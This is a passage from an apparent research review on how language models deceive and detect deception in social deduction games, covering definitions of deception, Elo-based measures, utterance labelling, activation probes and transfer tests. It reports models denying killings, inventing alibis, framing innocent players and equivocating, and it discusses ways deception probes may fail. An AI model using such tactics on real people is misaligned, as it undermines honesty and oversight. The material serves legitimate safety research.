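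Win rates can mislead even without such adaptation. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, point out that a player may decide badly and still win because of strong teammates, and that a Werewolf may survive by repeating what the villagers say. They built a test from more than 100 hours of televised Werewolf games. At important moments, a model chooses the best stance from several options, votes and infers roles, and the test compares its choices with those of outstanding human players. About half the models scored below 0.50. A good player might reasonably have chosen differently, so the scores partly measure agreement with those players' style. Still, a model whose score on this test improved with training would have learned something about reading people, because the players in these recorded games could not have adapted to it or shared a code with it.

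Other controls could distinguish between the remaining explanations. To measure persuasion, researchers could give a trained and an untrained model the same suspicion, have each write a message, and show both messages to the same listeners, including people. To look for codes, they could have another model paraphrase every message before the other players read it. Paraphrasing should break a code that depends on particular wording but leave real arguments intact. Replacing half the trained villagers with untrained ones would expose codes that depend on behaviour.

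The untrained models in such comparisons also need good prompts. *Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent that won a Mafia competition with no reported training. The agent records who has accused or defended whom, and chooses a tone for each message. Its rating, calculated from its results against other entrants, was 13.9, compared with 7.8 for the runner-up. If a trained model outperforms an untrained one given a plain prompt, better notes may therefore have produced the same improvement without training.

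### Transfer to other tasks

It is unknown whether any of these skills carry over to tasks outside the games. Sarkar and colleagues did not test this, and neither did the 2026 paper, though it suggests that similar rewards could be used to train tutors and mediators. The nearest evidence is that a small model trained on Hanabi also improved at a cooperative guessing game. A first test would be to train a model on Werewolf and measure how well it infers roles in Avalon. A harder test would be to measure how well it infers what people in an ordinary discussion know or want.

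Such tests should also look for harmful transfer. A model that has learned to steer votes as the Minion might become more willing to mislead people outside the game. Researchers could compare it with a copy trained only to infer players' roles, in conversations where a false statement would help the model reach a goal.

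## When does misleading play count as deception, and how is it measured?

Language models playing social deduction games deny killings, invent alibis and steer suspicion towards innocent players, even when nobody has trained them for the game or told them to lie. Whether this is deception depends on the definition, and researchers use several. Most experiments measure something simpler than deception under any of these definitions, such as who won or what kind of words a player used.

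### Three definitions

Under the broadest definition, an agent deceives another if it causes the other to believe something false and benefits from that belief. This definition doesn't require intent, so it covers both a moth whose wing markings look like an owl's eyes and an Avalon Spy who claims to be loyal.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues added intention in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their account. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ. The account defines belief and intention by behaviour, so it can apply to a program without any assumption about its inner life:

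- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.
- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be content with an alternative policy.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak S. S earns 2 points if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S earns 2 by defending, whereas retreating would provoke an attack and earn 1.

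When S is weak, T acts as though it had seen a strong opponent, so it falsely believes that S is strong. To test for intention, suppose T would never attack, whatever S did. A weak S would then retreat and earn 3, so its only reason to defend is to influence T. All the conditions hold, so S deceives T. In games this small, a program can check for deception by trying every possible situation. For a language model, a researcher would have to find out what the model would have said if the vote were already settled.

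Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the problem of intention by looking only for knowing falsehoods, statements that a model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes: text in front of the model that clearly establishes the fact, a different answer once researchers remove the pressure to lie, or training that required the model to absorb the fact. Their definition excludes true but misleading statements and includes knowing falsehoods that nobody believes.

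### Three cases

| Case | Causes a false belief and benefits | Ward and colleagues' account | Knowing falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Spy claims to be loyal because the game requires a bluff | Yes, if someone believes it | Yes, if someone believes it and the Spy says it to affect their decision | Yes |
| An Impostor keeps its distance | Only if this makes it look more innocent | Yes, if others treat it as innocent and it stays away to avoid their votes | No |
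| A language model denies a killing it committed | Yes, if someone believes it | Yes, if someone believes it and the model says it to affect their decision | Yes, if the model still has the killing in its context |

The rules can make a bluff useful for winning, or they can make it compulsory. Avalon does not dictate what Spies say, but a Spy who admits its role will probably lose. That Spy still has a choice, so its bluff can meet all three definitions. If the rules instead made every player announce "I am loyal" at the start, the announcement would convey no information and the Spy would have no alternative, so the first two definitions would not apply. Hollinsworth and colleagues require the Spy to assert something it knows is false. The Spy would know the words were false, but it is doubtful whether reciting a compulsory line counts as asserting it.

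The hardest case is an Impostor that keeps away from the other players. If they learn nothing about it, as may have happened in Hidden Agenda, it has caused no false belief, but it can still satisfy Ward and colleagues' conditions for deception. A Crewmate with no evidence doesn't vote against the Impostor, just as if it had seen proof of the Impostor's innocence, and would vote differently after seeing it kill. By the behavioural test, the Crewmate has a false belief, even if it would describe itself as unsure. The conditions, at least as Sahbane and colleagues restate them, don't require the Impostor to have caused that belief. Whether the Impostor counts as deceptive therefore depends on whether it would still have stayed away if nobody could vote against it.

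A killer's denial seems the clearest case of deception, but a model that has lost track of the game may deny a killing by mistake. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) define a lie as an intentional false statement, and deception as any statement or action that aims to mislead for advantage. Their example of lying without deception is hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, but this conflicts with their requirement that a lie be intentional. The example shows how easily a measure of false statements can be mistaken for a measure of lying.

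### Wins and ratings

Win rates are the easiest measure of deception to collect, but they also depend on every other skill in the game and, as Song and colleagues pointed out, on the strength of a player's teammates.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso adjust for the strength of the opposition with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Their text version of Among Us has five crewmates and two impostors, who discuss for three rounds before each vote. An impostor with rating R, facing crewmates whose ratings average C, has an expected chance of winning of

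E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After each game, an impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is its expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates who average 1,500 has an expected chance of 64 per cent, so it gains about 11.5 points if it wins and loses about 20.5 if it loses. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call this rating Deception Elo, and they calculate a Detection Elo for crewmates in the same way.

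Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the others, but smaller and older models were about as good at detection. The researchers conclude that AI progress favours deceiving over detecting.

The ratings only weakly support that conclusion. Impostors can win by killing efficiently or by lasting until the 50-step limit, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. A crewmate also has four teammates, while an impostor has one, so one strong crewmate affects the result less. Detection ratings would therefore probably be close together even if models differed as much at detecting as at deceiving. In the 3D version of Among Us described in *Lies We Can See*, 12 models played 1,152 games, and their win rates as impostor and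 as crewmate correlated at 0.71, though general competence at moving around the map could explain much of that correlation.

### Separating deceiving, detecting and disclosing

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to one conversation. Its game, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds, then vote to arrest someone. The detective needs to share the truth, the mafioso needs to discredit it, and the remaining villager has to decide between them.

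If p is the probability that the mafioso wins, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m measures the mafioso's deception, d the detective's disclosure and v the villager's sensitivity to the difference. With m − d = 0.5 and v = 2, the right-hand side is 1 and the mafioso wins 73 per cent of the time. With v = 0, the villager ignores the difference and the mafioso wins half the time. A negative v would mean that the villager tends to side with the weaker case.

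Costa and Vicente estimated these values for ten models from 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations of models. They then predicted win rates for combinations they had left out. Their typical error was about 8.5 percentage points (mean squared error 0.0073), compared with 17.7 points (0.0312) for always predicting 50 per cent. Always predicting the average win rate would have been a harder baseline to beat, because the win rates cluster around it. They tested only combinations in which one model held at least two of the roles, so they do not know how well the formula predicts games among three different models.

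Models differed widely in how well they detected the mafioso. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 was correct 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8 per cent of games, but Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role at all in 69.9 per cent. If deception had been measured by win rate, the mafioso would have been credited with deceiving the villager in many games where the detective had said nothing useful.

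Even here, detection means voting correctly, which is not quite the same as forming the right belief. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, then voted to arrest them. Detectives also did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last. Because m depends only on how the villager votes, it does not show whether a mafioso won by lying, by raising fair doubts or by writing more fluently.

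### Labels on what players say

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of text-based Among Us with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2. They used Gemini to sort the utterances into falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts) and equivocation (being vague or noncommittal). Of the utterances they counted as deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocation, 2.2 per cent falsification and 0.7 per cent concealment, and the rest were missing or impossible to classify.

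None of the three was reliably linked to winning. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (r = 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more utterances of every kind.

The labels are doubtful. The paper lists no category for honest speech, so it is unclear how the classifier labelled innocent but vague remarks. Two people who labelled 50 utterances agreed on 73 per cent of them, less than the roughly 84 per cent expected if both had assigned labels at random in the proportions reported for the full set. Gemini gave very consistent labels when run three times, but a classifier can repeat the same mistake. The finding that these agents rarely tell outright lies is plausible, but it rests on one model and on a category that is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution.

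Other text-based measures have the same weakness. Kao (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4-Turbo guess the mafia from transcripts of 35 games between GPT-4o agents and 28 between people. GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate on the GPT-4o games, which Kao takes as a sign of better deception. The innocent players may instead have been harder to recognise, since all the players in those games were copies of one model and may have sounded alike. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf in Chinese, acknowledges that earlier research suggests which features of language to examine but has not validated them as measures of deception by language models.

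### Checking words and actions against the game

The game log can be used to check whether a statement is true. For example, if an impostor claims to have been in the medical bay, the log shows where it was. But the log doesn't show whether the impostor remembered its location, unless the log is also in the model's context. Checking statements against the log also can't identify true statements chosen to mislead.

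*Lies We Can See* adds evidence about purpose, because its impostors attach a private one-line note to many of their actions explaining what each is for. Two of the authors studied 48 game logs and defined 23 kinds of deceptive act. Eleven of these, such as pretending to do a task or checking for witnesses before a kill, involve no speech. A language model then labelled the remaining games. The notes help distinguish a faked task from aimless wandering, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced the action.

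In 192 games that varied the agents' memory, planning and prompts, impostor wins correlated most strongly with taking witnesses into account when killing (0.43) and fleeing after a kill (0.41). They correlated less with accusing someone else (0.16) and not at all with inventing an alibi. The paper concludes that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception.

That conclusion follows largely from the game's rules. Impostors win by killing, so any label that requires a kill will correlate with winning. Alibis and other talk also had little chance to affect who won, because votes rarely removed both impostors. The crewmates won 105 of the 192 games, 98 by completing their missions and only seven by voting out the impostors.

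Pretending to do tasks is a better example of deception, because it has no other obvious use. Across six models, those that pretended more often won more often as impostors (r = 0.72). However, these were the three best and three worst of the 12 models, and choosing extremes tends to exaggerate a correlation. In the 192 earlier games, the correlation was slightly negative. The main experiments also gave every agent a full map with each player's last known position, because impostors with only a first-person view had made no kills in ten games.

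### Detectors inside and outside the model

A detector can also read a model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network as it processes text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used linear probes, which calculate

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is a list of 5,120 activations from a middle layer of the model Phi-4. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive examples score close to 1. Some of the training data were factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The researchers then applied the probes to Among Us, where another model, GPT-4o-mini, had labelled each action for lying and for deception.

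A probe trained on a separate set of contrasting honest and dishonest examples reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The probe was trained on no examples from the game, so it must have picked up something the two settings share.

The probes may be detecting the model's role instead of deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that their deception label is very closely correlated with being an Impostor, and the prompt tells the model which role it has. A probe that only recognised that the model was playing the bad character would score nearly as well, and they acknowledge that their probes might work for uninteresting reasons of this kind. The probes also failed on ordinary questions where the text contained wrong answers but the model had no instruction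 to be dishonest. Their explanation is that the probes respond to trying to deceive, but the failure is equally consistent with probes that respond to the assigned role. A stricter test would use only Impostors and check whether a probe can tell their false statements from their true ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report a test with this kind of control, though not in a game. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and no one could tell from the words alone which denials were lies. A more complex probe of the models' activations still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

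Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found an internal feature linked to honesty that identified Impostors with an AUROC of 0.967, but their attempts to use such features to make Llama 3.3 more honest failed. Weak steering changed nothing, and strong steering made the model hallucinate.

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained a detector that uses only the conversation and the public record of the game. They count something as deception only if the speaker intends to make someone form or keep a belief that the speaker thinks is false. They produced 5,000 utterances for 250 simplified games of Avalon, with three Good players, two Evil ones and no Merlin. Software fixed the roles and mission results in advance, and language models wrote most of the dialogue to fit assigned tactics, such as evidence sharing or reverse accusation. One Good player, the investigator, has to name the two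 Evil players.

After training on 225 games, the best version of an eight-billion-parameter model named exactly the right pair in 18 of the 25 remaining games. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18, GPT-5.6 Sol 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. With so few games, the gap between 18 and 16 means little, but the eight-billion-parameter model had solved only 6 or 12 before training, depending on the prompt.

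The results were weaker on 20 games between people. Every trained detector did better than the untrained model across individual rounds. But the best detector from the first test named the right pair at the end in only 35 per cent of games, while the untrained model did so in 40 per cent with one prompt and 20 per cent with another. Saad and colleagues assigned the purpose of each invented utterance, so the labels are clean, but a detector may learn how language models write an "Evil" line instead of how people mislead each other.

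### What games show about models elsewhere

Critics of these experiments argue that the rules of the game both call for lying and permit it. An Impostor that confessed would be playing badly, and the other players know that someone will try to fool them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that winning Among Us requires deception and that models have probably read about the game in training. On the critics' view, the results show at most that a model can deceive when its role calls for it.

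Some evidence suggests that they show even less, because scores depend so much on the set-up. In *Lies We Can See*, GPT-4.1-mini's win rate as an impostor fell from 60 to 25 per cent when the researchers changed only how the crewmates, also GPT-4.1-mini, remembered and planned. Skill at deceiving may not carry over even to a new opponent. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on three hidden-role games against a single opponent. The majority side's gains carried over to an unfamiliar opponent, but the hidden side won 37.5 per cent of games against it both before and after training. *Lies We Can See* itself calls what it measures "game-bounded behavioral deception".

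Golechha and Garriga-Alonso reply that the game stands in for real situations in which deception would help an agent reach its goal. In a blog post, *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception*, they add that their prompts state only the rules and objectives and never tell the model to lie. Lying under these prompts shows that models can work out for themselves that it would help, but not that they would choose to lie where lying isn't part of the game.

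A game can measure whether a model chooses to deceive if it also lets the model be honest. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one player has private information that could help keep the others out of a "death room". Models deceived the others in 73 per cent of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 6 to 100 per cent. If the game's incentives alone determined their behaviour, the models should have acted much more alike. When the other players knew that someone had inside information, but not who, deception fell in six of eight models and stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. These differences are the best evidence that games can reveal a model's own tendencies, though models may also differ in how they understand the game.

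The objection that the rules permit lying is also much weaker when applied to detection. The villager in Mini-Mafia has a clear incentive to find the truth, yet Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than chance in that role. A model that relies on reports from other agents could have the same problem outside a game. It is less certain that models in general deceive better than they detect, because the Elo ratings suggest a gap but the win rates in the 3D game do not.

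The most direct evidence about transfer comes from the models trained on hidden-role games. In games, they became more likely to frame players they knew to be innocent. They were also tested on AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which telling the truth conflicts with the agent's goal. There they told fewer outright lies but concealed and equivocated more. Whether this makes them more honest depends on the definition of deception. They would look more honest if only knowing falsehoods counted, but might show no improvement if the measure were the false beliefs they left in others.
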